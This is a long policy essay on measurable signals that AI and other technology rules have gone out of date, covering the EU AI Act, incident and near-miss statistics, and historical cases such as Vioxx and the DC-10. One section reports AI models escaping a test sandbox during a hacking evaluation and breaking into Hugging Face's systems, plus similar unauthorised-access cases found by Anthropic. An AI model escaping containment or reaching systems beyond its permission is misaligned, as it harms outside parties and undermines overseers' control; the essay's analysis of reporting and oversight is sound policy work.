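# Leading Indicators That AI Rules Need Revisiting, and Proposals for Pre-Committed Review Triggers

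## What makes a rulebook outdated, and what counts as a leading indicator

The rulebook for a technology consists of the statutes, regulations, codes and official thresholds that govern it. These rules rest on assumptions about what the technology can do, who uses it and how it goes wrong. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) illustrates this with traffic law. Speed limits exist because cars can go fast enough for collisions to do harm, and no rule limits their altitude because they stay on the ground. Lawmakers seldom write such assumptions down, so they go unnoticed until one stops being true and the rule stays in force without the fact that justified it. Regulators have often learned of this from an accident. The practical questions are whether they can learn of it sooner from a measurable signal (such as a count of incidents, an AI model's score on a test, or the number of firms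 that depend on one supplier), and whether a legislature can commit in advance to act on that signal.

### Why rules fall behind

The usual explanation for outdated rules is that technology moves faster than governance and regulation. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls this the pacing problem. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant adds that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, while new technologies also raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement. A faster regulator with the same remit would still miss those questions. Bennett Moses is wary of describing law and technology as racing, because that assumes both move along one track and that their positions can be measured. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, cause no legal problems. Problems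 arise when an invention makes possible some conduct that an existing rule assumed was impossible. The pacing problem is a fair description of the general condition, but it doesn't help a regulator decide which of several hundred rules to reopen this year.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty as a dilemma. While a technology is young, society can still steer it, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the effort. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a line that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They complain that later writers cite the dilemma and neglect Collingridge's recommendations, which were to make decisions that are easy to correct, keep several technical options open at once, and search continually for error. A leading indicator is part of that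 search, and it addresses the knowledge half of the dilemma by revealing trouble while change is still easy.

Regulation has since worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that Collingridge drew mainly on the 1960s and 1970s (nuclear power, air and water pollution, and earlier experience with the car), and that industrial democracies have since brought many such risks under control. One reason is that a new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. A new factory process, for example, may emit familiar pollutants that regulators can measure. Control still tends to come late, after millions of polluting cars are on the road. The article counts this pattern as success only where the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible loss.

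That proviso largely determines how useful a leading indicator is. A regulator can wait and count the harm if it builds slowly and people can undo it, but not if it is sudden or permanent. The article lists risks from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among those that have proved hardest to manage, and general-purpose AI fits that description rather well.

### Four ways for a rule to go out of date

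A rule is outdated when a factual assumption behind it no longer holds, so that it now protects too little or burdens too much. Bennett Moses similarly calls a rule obsolete when its justification depends on "a premise that no longer exists". The definition used here excludes rules that were bad from the start and rules whose factual assumptions still hold but whose values have fallen out of favour. Those rules may also deserve repeal, but measuring a technology would not reveal this in advance.

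A rule can fail in one of its numbers, its scope, its organising idea or its purpose. Distinguishing these matters because some need much larger repairs than others.

A rulebook is outdated in the mildest way when only a number in it is wrong. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If engineers learn to reach the same capability with a tenth of the computation, models as capable as those the legislators had in mind would fall below that threshold, but the principle of placing heavier duties on more capable models would still be sound. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, so once someone notices the problem,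 it can be corrected without a new law.

Adjusting a figure cannot fix a rule whose scope is wrong. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, and drafted it around the digital tapes then in use. Copying later moved to the internet, outside the Act's terms, and owners were not paid for most of it. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal the Act, but it no longer covers the conduct that matters, and only further legislation could achieve the original goal.

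A wrong organising idea is a more basic fault, because it makes the rule draw its distinctions in the wrong place. American courts in the 1840s held that railway workers accepted the risks of their job, partly because workers were thought to be best placed to prevent accidents. Power brakes and automatic couplers undermined that reasoning, since the companies decided whether to buy them. Of the 94,787 new freight cars in the United States in 1890, only 16,287 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress made safety equipment compulsory, and railways that went without it could no longer argue in their defence that workers had accepted the risk. Bennett Moses classes this as poor targeting, which is fair, but the premise about who could keep the railway safe had failed, so adjusting a number within the old doctrine would not have helped.

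Finally, a burden can lose its purpose. A California provision of 1872 conclusively presumed that the child of a wife living with her husband was legitimate, unless he was impotent. The rule probably spared courts from speculating about what they could not find out. Litigants began using blood tests as evidence in the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to admit them until 1980, about half a century after that first signal. Radio is a less clear example. The Radio Act of 1927 responded to interference, which at the time only separate frequencies could prevent, but techniques dating from the 1940s allow transmitters to share a frequency. Bennett Moses accepts that exclusive rights to frequencies might still be the best arrangement on other grounds, and asks for re-evaluation rather than abolition. Most evidence that a rule is out of date should likewise prompt a review, which may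 keep the old rule for a new reason.

The radio and paternity rules had become too strict for their original reasons, while the recording law had become too weak. One rule can be both. Bennett Moses imagines a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep the park quiet and clean, and two later inventions. The ban needlessly excludes a silent, harmless "bubble car" but doesn't cover a noisy "hover car" that flies over the park. A regulator watching only for harm would notice the hover car but never learn about the bubble car. Excess strictness results in products that nobody launches and tests that nobody runs, which are much harder to count than injuries.

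Broader drafting can't fully prevent a rule from becoming outdated, because any rule specific enough to bind anyone contains an assumption that may fail. Bennett Moses gives the example of a rule that requires anti-lock brakes. Rewriting it as a maximum stopping distance would make it fair to every kind of brake now on sale, but it would still unfairly exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A drafter who kept broadening the rule towards its real goal would end up with a law requiring everyone to act so as to preserve human life. That law would cover every invention but give a car manufacturer no specific standard to meet.

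### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The AI Act is a recent and unusually well-documented case of a wrong organising idea. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* described the April 2021 draft as "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices". The Commission wanted the definition of AI to be as technology-neutral as possible. It sorted systems into risk levels by their "intended purpose", an approach borrowed from product safety law. A system intended for hiring, education or policing could count as high-risk and carry heavy duties, while one with a trivial purpose would carry few or none. An annex listed high-risk uses whose risks had already materialised or probably would soon, and the Commission could add other uses within areas the draft specified.

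The underlying assumption is that an AI system has a purpose chosen by its maker. That is true of machinery and toys, but a large language model can write a poem, debug a program and summarise a patient's notes, so it has no single intended purpose. The Commission's power to add uses to the list could not fix this, because the missing item was a kind of model and the list covered only uses.

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the final Act contains a separate chapter on general-purpose models. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel (2025) argues that ChatGPT took lawmakers by surprise, and he treats the scramble to insert the chapter in mid-drafting as proof that "emergence defeats prediction".

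The Council's own papers make this hard to accept as it stands. On 29 November 2021, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release, the Presidency of the Council, the body in which the member states negotiate EU law, circulated a compromise text. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) stated that general-purpose systems should not count as having an intended purpose, and that placing one on the market should not trigger any of the Act's requirements. The Presidency had identified the gap and proposed to leave it open. By May 2022 the next Presidency, held by France, had changed course. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems* reports that the member states were discussing a new definition. The common position that followed, described in the Council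 of the EU's press release *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk ones, and left the details to a later implementing act. The press release is dated 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, which is surely too soon for the position to have been a response to it.

So the drafters had the information. A weaker form of Schrepel's claim still holds, since people who had foreseen how much would come to depend on these models would probably not have begun by exempting them. But the category's failure was documented well before ChatGPT's release, which supposedly revealed it. The release probably made the problem riskier to ignore more than it added to what anyone knew about it.

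BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, opposed the repair, objecting that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". That was true of the draft, but the draft's logic of classifying applications by purpose was also its problem. In the political deal of 8 December 2023, negotiators kept the original risk categories and added rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models posing systemic risks, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The rules still classify applications by purpose, and they now also classify models by capability.

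According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its general-purpose rules began to apply on 2 August 2025, some thirty-two months after ChatGPT's release. Even that pace depended on luck, because the text was still a draft and negotiators could add a chapter to it. Had the Act passed in early 2022, the Commission's delegated powers would have let it amend only the annexes, and a new chapter would have required a full legislative procedure, which Schrepel says takes years.

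### Signals, thresholds and triggers

A leading indicator is a measurable signal that moves before a rule visibly fails, early enough for lawmakers to change the rule. A lagging indicator, such as deaths, insurance payouts or court judgments, moves only after the harm has happened. The European Commission's 2021 list of high-risk uses rested partly on lagging evidence, since it favoured risks that had already materialised. The draft regulated AI by its intended use, and a leading indicator of the flaw in that approach would have been the number of models on sale with no particular use attached. OpenAI had been selling access to one such model, GPT-3, since 2020.

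How early a warning must come depends on the repair. The Commission can amend a computation threshold by delegated act, so a year's warning might be ample. The AI Act took three years and three months to get from proposal to entry into force, so a year's warning of a flaw in its structure would have been too late. The more fundamental the failed assumption, the earlier the warning must come, but officials are least likely to have written down their fundamental assumptions and assigned someone to watch them.

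People often confuse an indicator with its legal effect. Article 51 of the AI Act shows the difference. The indicator is the amount of computation used in training. It stands in for a model's capabilities, which are harder to observe, and the Act's preamble, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The threshold is the figure of 10^25. Crossing it creates a legal presumption, which is close to a pure automatic trigger, meaning a condition that changes a legal duty without anyone making a new decision. It falls short of one because a presumption can be contested.

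A review trigger is more modest because it obliges an authority to re-examine a rule when a condition is met, but leaves the outcome open. For example, a clause could require the Commission to reopen the 10^25 figure within six months if any model below that figure matched the models above it on an agreed set of tests. The Act's existing review clauses are looser. Schrepel notes that the Commission "may" propose changes in response to technological breakthroughs, but does not have to. Some regulators outside AI have combined a duty to review with a programme for gathering the evidence, which is known as planned adaptation.

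The imaginary clause also shows how easy it is to confuse a signal about a model with a signal about the rule. Training computation shows which duties apply to a model, but not whether 10^25 is still the right threshold. To judge the threshold, a regulator needs a signal about the rule, such as a model trained with little computation that performs like one trained with much more.

### How to judge an indicator

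Any candidate indicator can be judged on five criteria. Lead time is the interval between a usable signal and the failure it predicted. The hit rate is the share of outdated rules that the indicator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound rules that it flags. Ease of measurement covers who holds the data, what it costs to collect, and whether two people counting the same events would reach the same total. Ease of manipulation becomes important once a legal duty depends on the number, because the companies concerned then have a reason to manipulate it. The regulator may also have a reason to do so if reopening the rule would be embarrassing.

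Of these, the false-alarm rate is the hardest to judge by intuition, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of a rulebook's 200 rules are about to become outdated. A signal fires for 15 of those 20 and for 36 of the 180 sound rules.

| | About to become outdated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal fires | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| No signal | 5 | 144 | 149 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Only 15 of the 51 alarms are right, or 29%, even though the hit rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Sound rules outnumber failing ones nine to one, so false alarms on a fifth of the sound rules outnumber correct alarms on three-quarters of the failing ones. In general, if *b* is the share of rules about to fail, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

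A perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct alarms only to 36% (20 of 56), while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 45% (15 of 33). The share would also rise if rules went out of date faster. With 40 failing rules instead of 20, 48% of alarms would be correct, even with no improvement in the signal. This helps somewhat with AI, where a given rule is probably more likely to fail within a few years than a rule about lifts.

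A signal can be worth having even if 71% of its alarms are false. A rule picked at random from the 200 has a 10% chance of being about to fail. That chance is 29% if the signal has raised an alarm about the rule and about 3% if it hasn't. Whether that is good enough depends on what the alarm sets off. If each alarm triggers a review, 15 reviews will find something and 36 will end with the rule left alone. An automatic trigger would change those 36 sound rules along with the 15 bad ones.

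The example depends on how "about to" is defined. If the window is two years, an alarm that comes five years before a real failure counts as false. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate should therefore also give the window.

Real figures for this table are scarce. The historical record consists mostly of case studies, and scholars and investigators chose most of the cases because something went wrong. Collingridge, for example, based a general dilemma on the most troubled technologies of the time. Rules that keep working rarely become case studies. Bennett Moses mentions only in passing that a car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules written before such windows existed. As a result, the literature covers the table's left-hand column in detail and leaves the middle one nearly blank.

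Investigations of failed rules can show lead times fairly well, because an investigator can go back through the files and date the first warning. Hit rates are less reliable, because the investigator already knows the outcome when choosing which of a hundred measurements to count as the warning. False-alarm rates can hardly be estimated at all, since the same measurement may have jumped a dozen times before when the rules were sound, and nobody held an inquiry that would have recorded it. To measure false-alarm rates, someone would have to choose the rules before knowing how they fared, log every alarm, and wait to see which rules failed.

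## Incident rates

A count of accidents is the signal a regulator is most likely to have already. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, defines an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm to individuals, property or the environment. This includes near misses, which people notice and report quite differently from injuries, so "incident" here means only an event that did harm. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which one could have happened. Aviation regulators measure exposure in flights, while drug researchers use patient-years, where one patient-year is one person taking a drug for a year.

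### What a count leaves out

Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports about an AI product in one year and 180 in the next. The count has risen by 80%, but use of the product has tripled, and a new legal duty has made companies report a larger share of incidents.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 180 |
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Reported events per 100 million uses | 10 | 6 |
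| Share of events that anyone reports | 10% | 25% |
| True events | 1,000 | 720 |
| True events per 100 million uses | 100 | 24 |

The number of reports equals the true incident rate per use, multiplied by exposure and by the share of incidents that people report. In this example, exposure tripled and the reported share grew two and a half times, so there would have been 750 reports in the second year if the true rate had stayed the same. There were 180 because the true rate fell by 76%.

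The error can also go in the other direction. If the reported share had halved to 5%, perhaps because the company had hidden its complaints form, 180 reports would represent 3,600 events. The true rate would then have risen from 100 to 120 per 100 million uses while the reported rate fell from 10 to 6. Correcting the count therefore requires both dividing by exposure and estimating the share of events reported, which nobody observes directly.

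Counts of rare events also vary by chance. A product that causes an average of three serious injuries a year will cause six or more in about one year in twelve, even if the product doesn't change. A regulator who reviewed any of a hundred such products that reached double its average would open about eight reviews a year because of chance alone.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller, in the United States in 1999. The heart attack rate in a trial called VIGOR gave an early warning about the drug, which the reporting system mostly failed to do. About 8,000 patients in the trial took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. The results, which Merck had in March 2000, showed that about 0.4% of the Vioxx patients had suffered heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on naproxen. The two groups were nearly equal in size and the researchers followed them for the same time,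 so differences in exposure could not explain the gap.

Nobody in the trial had taken a placebo, so the results could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not order a new warning on its own, and it did not agree on one with Merck until April 2002. A second trial, APPROVe, ended the dispute by comparing Vioxx with a placebo. It found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on the drug and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, four and a half years after the first results.

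Doctors could report suspected side effects to the FDA throughout this time, but they had little reason to suspect Vioxx when a patient had a heart attack, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis. On APPROVe's figures, 78 of every 150 such events among Vioxx patients would have happened without the drug. Doctors also leave most adverse reactions unreported: Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%. Voluntary reports work best for an injury so unusual that a single case points to the drug, and they work badly when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, although that can harm far more people.

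The same difficulty applies to some of the most serious allegations about AI. Roughly nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. Among 100 million chatbot users with that average risk, about 9,000 would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their distress with it beforehand. A transcript can still be damning in an individual case, but counting cases without a comparison group cannot show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides.

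For two years after VIGOR raised concerns about a drug, the FDA had worrying evidence but could not compel a label change, a sign that the rules themselves needed revisiting. The rules had assumed that trials before approval, supplemented by voluntary reports, would expose a serious risk, and that the manufacturer would then cooperate. In September 2007, Congress gave the FDA powers to order safety studies and new warnings after approval, and required it to build a surveillance system on the medical records and insurance claims of 100 million people. Such records cover patients who took a drug without harm as well as those who fell ill, so they supply the denominator that voluntary reports lack.

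### Firestone tyres and the General Motors switch

American car regulation went through a similar reform earlier, with less encouraging results. In July 1998, an analyst at the insurer State Farm told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of 21 cases in which the tread had come off Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. The agency opened an investigation in May 2000, and Firestone recalled millions of tyres that August. By then, Ford had replaced the tyres on cars in several other countries, but no rule required it to tell NHTSA.

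Congress responded within months with a law requiring early-warning reporting. Carmakers must regularly send NHTSA data on death and injury claims, property damage, consumer complaints, warranty claims and reports from their field staff. They also report how many vehicles of each model they have made, so the agency can calculate rates and compare one model with its rivals, which no AI regulator can do today.

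The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) missed a defect in the General Motors ignition switch. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several related models, a knock or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of its running position while the car was moving. This cut the engine, and if the car then crashed, as sometimes happened, the airbags did not inflate. In 2007 a NHTSA official proposed investigating airbag failures in these cars. A review panel rejected the proposal, partly because the Cobalt's record did not stand out from those of similar cars, and the agency dropped the matter again in 2010. General Motors engineers had known of trouble with the switch since before the Cobalt went on sale, but the company did not begin its recall until February 2014. The recall eventually covered 2.6 million cars, and the company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

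NHTSA already had a key clue in its files. In 2007, a Wisconsin state trooper who had examined a fatal Cobalt crash wrote that the ignition was out of its running position and that this might explain why the airbags did not deploy. But the agency's early-warning system sorted events by component, so reports of this defect were spread over several categories. A stall looked like an engine or electrical fault, and an airbag that failed to deploy looked like an airbag fault. In a 2015 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised both the loose categories and the agency's handling of the data. An incident rate can only rise within a category that someone has defined, and NHTSA's staff did not yet think of the ignition switch as part of the airbag system. More data of the same kind would probably not have helped much, but an engineer with time to read the trooper's report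 might have.

### AI incident data in 2026

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The database's editors added another 148 between May and July 2026, an annual rate of 592.

The last step is a mistake, and Atherton (2026) warns against it in *AI Incident Roundup*. The editors created the 148 entries in those months, but some of the events are years old, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. At least fifteen entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton became curious about manipulated media around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. This research is valuable because it records events that the international media ignored, but it also means the count depends partly on what one editor chose to read. Our World in Data's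 *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing too. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes using language models to classify the database's entries by type and severity, which makes them easier to search but doesn't change the sample.

The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects its data automatically, listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026. That is roughly eleven times as many entries as the AI Incident Database had by the end of July. Much of the gap comes from the word "hazard", which covers events that might plausibly lead to harm, but which the monitor's software applies to people talking about harm. It filed a United Nations official's call for regulation as a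 hazard, and AI executives' statements on 12 September in favour of slowing down as two more. The count therefore rises when people worry about AI, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It is also unstable. Another copy of the OECD page, with a newest entry two days later, shows about 17,048, nearly 600 fewer, with no explanation.

The OECD page shows that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. News volume is a poor measure of exposure, though, because a month full of product launches would lower the share without making anyone safer.

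### What companies must report

Official reporting should be better than press cuttings, because developers know what happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most computation-heavy models. Under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, they must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Cal OES runs a confidential portal for developers and the public, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

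The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026) count four categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. A government would hear about most events in the first three categories even without a reporting law.

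Outsiders also cannot see how many reports have come in. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the office's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked a state official whether the portal had received any reports. He talked about cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Mission Local reported that Bauer-Kahan also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

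Europe is further behind with most of its rules. The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments have delayed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Serious-incident reporting for those systems can hardly produce a useful data series before then. The amendments also send some reports to the Commission's AI Office, including those on systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025. No official count of incidents reported under either the Californian or the European rules appears to be public.

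There is disagreement about how wide the reporting duty should be. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of a risk, including surprising capabilities and security failures that hurt nobody. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants clearly scoped definitions and thinks voluntary channels generally suit lesser events better. The Forum has a point about definitions, since a rate is only meaningful if companies count the same thing. But a category of incident that almost never occurs can't show a trend, however precisely the law defines it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and they say California still has to get enough information on serious incidents to the government.

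None of these duties would supply data on exposure, meaning how much a model is used. An incident report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of a model was involved, but not how many times the model had run without trouble. Developers have that information in their logs, but the right unit depends on the harm, such as miles for robotaxis or users for chatbots. For agents that work alone, hours of unsupervised operation would probably be a fairer measure than number of tasks, because a task that once meant answering a question may now mean a day's programming. If tasks become ten times longer and the danger per hour halves, the incident rate per task still rises fivefold.

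### The OpenAI disclosure of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident". During an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, its models left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible.

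Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous models, list events that could trigger such an order, and require companies to report incidents. Lieu cited the disclosure as a reason for urgency.

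Two days is very fast, but Congress already had related proposals. Moran had introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's announcement. It would give companies seven days to report certain dangerous events to the Commerce Department, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) adds that two other members had released a broader draft with a reporting duty earlier that month. The incident drew attention to existing proposals, much as ChatGPT drew attention to the general-purpose chapter of the EU's AI Act. How quickly a bill is introduced is also a weak measure of response, since the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September, according to Mission Local.

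A state official told the August hearing that the incident fell short of the threshold in SB 53, the California law meant to cover such events, and that the state knew of it through voluntary disclosure. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the law's failure to cover the incident to its exclusion for safety evaluations. Arnold and Llerena, who read the text more closely, are less sure that the exclusion applies, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill and not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to meet. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by late August OpenAI was asking the state to strengthen the law.

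The July incident was one event over an unknown amount of testing, so it could not show whether such escapes were becoming more frequent. But one counterexample was enough to cast doubt on the assumption behind three states' reporting laws that the incidents worth knowing about would nearly always involve injury or enormous loss. A trend is better evidence for deciding whether to adjust a number in a rule, but waiting for one mostly wastes time when the rule's scope is wrong.

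A sudden run of incident reports can reflect more searching rather than more incidents. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own cyber tests and announced on 30 July that it had found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the first search had missed. That case dated from January 2026, half a year before the OpenAI incident that had been described as unprecedented. Meta also disclosed an incident. A chart of public reports by date would show a sharp rise in late July because companies had started looking harder.

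Anthropic's search also produced something close to an incident rate, with three cases in 141,000 transcripts, or about two per 100,000. The figure is rough because the search relied on an AI agent that may have missed other cases, and it covers cyber tests with possible internet access, not ordinary use. Even so, if several developers published such a figure every quarter using a common definition, a regulator could start to distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in searching.

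### How early the warnings came

| Case | First usable signal | Public outcome | Lead time | What the incident rate showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firestone tyres | July 1998, an insurer's 21 cases | August 2000, recall | 2 years | The insurer supplied a count, not a rate |
| Vioxx | March 2000, VIGOR trial | September 2004, withdrawal | 4½ years | A clear difference in a controlled trial |
| General Motors switch | 2007, a trooper's report and a proposed investigation | February 2014, recall | About 7 years | Nothing unusual |
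| OpenAI incident | May 2026, irregular activity inside the company | July 2026, disclosure | About 2 months | No rate existed |

The lead times in the three older cases were long enough for almost any repair. Doubt about the evidence, a lack of legal power or a filing system that split the problem up delayed action. The Vioxx case was the only one in which an incident rate gave the warning, and a controlled trial was needed to produce that rate. All four cases are famous failures, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

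The OpenAI row is a different kind of case. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but outsiders learned of it only afterwards. Even if someone had told a legislature, it could not have acted within two months, though an agency that already had the power to act perhaps could have.

In the three older cases, people were already being hurt when the signal appeared. An incident rate can give warning before a rule fails, but only after the first people have been hurt, so it is useless against a catastrophe that needs to happen only once. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If AI agents complete a million tasks without a disaster, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three per million. At a billion tasks a year, that would still allow up to about 3,000 disasters annually.

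## Near-miss reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either by luck or because a last safeguard held. Examples include an airliner that barely clears a mountain and a reactor whose relief valve sticks open while the plant happens to be running at low power. A near miss can expose a weakness before people get hurt, which is when the incident rate would begin to change.

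Safety managers count near misses on the theory that they have the same causes as accidents and happen much more often, which makes a change in danger easier to detect. Suppose a serious accident happens once in ten years on average, and related near misses happen 30 times a year. If the danger doubles, the chance of an accident in a given year rises only from about 10% to 18%, and a regulator could easily see nothing unusual for years. Near misses would rise to about 60 a year, which would happen by chance only about once in a million years if the danger had not changed. This calculation works only if near misses and accidents rise together and people keep reporting the same share of near misses.

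### Heinrich's ratio

Around 1930, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, counted 300 accidents that hurt nobody and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. If that ratio were constant, a factory that halved its near misses would also halve its serious injuries.

Heinrich's ratio does not seem to be constant. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, his original data are no longer available, and the safety writer Fred Manuele noticed that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explanation. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) reports that the ratio varied widely in emergency department visits and medication errors, and that British road accidents contradicted it too. Such variation is to be expected because the share of mishaps that end badly depends on the hazard. Tripping on a kerb, for example, is less likely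 to cause serious injury than touching a high-voltage line.

In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used data from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether events in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Each additional reportable event without an injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a death, but only 2% higher odds after adjusting for hours worked and the mine's other injuries. Each additional permanently disabling injury was associated with 37% higher odds after adjustment.

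The mines also reported 148,899 injuries and 22,140 events without injury. The law requires mines to report only certain events without injury, such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than half an hour, and a longer list would have changed the ratio.

Mines where someone died had averaged 1.21 non-injury events per 200,000 hours worked in the previous year, compared with 0.18 at other mines. The type of mine probably explains much of that gap, because roof falls happen in underground mines and nearly half the sample were sand and gravel operations. An inspector could reasonably use these counts to decide which mines to visit, but they predict deaths poorly. A regulator who wants to know whether a rule is out of date may learn more from the details of a single event, which can show which assumption has failed.

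### Windsor, Davis-Besse and Dulles

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came off in flight near Windsor, Ontario. The cabin floor partly collapsed and damaged the control cables that ran through it. The pilots landed safely, and eleven of the 67 people on board had minor injuries, according to *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates US air accidents but does not regulate airlines.

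The designers had assumed that ground staff could not stow the door's handle unless the latches had locked, but the Windsor incident showed that this was wrong. The NTSB recommended a better lock and a way to relieve the pressure on the floor if a door still failed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, drafted a directive to make a repair compulsory. As the FAA acknowledges in its own history of the case, it then agreed to let the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, issue service bulletins instead. Airlines did not have to follow the bulletins. An earlier warning came in 1970, when a cargo door blew off during certification tests, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*.

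On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris, and all 346 people on board died. Its maintenance records stated that mechanics had fitted a plate to stop anyone forcing the handle shut, but investigators found none. The NTSB letter *Safety Recommendation(s) A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) dates the FAA's compulsory repair directive to 6 March, three days after the crash. The warning had come nearly 21 months before the crash.

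The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had a near miss in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the water level rose in the vessel the operators were watching. They concluded that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency pumps. There was no serious damage because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and operators shut a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

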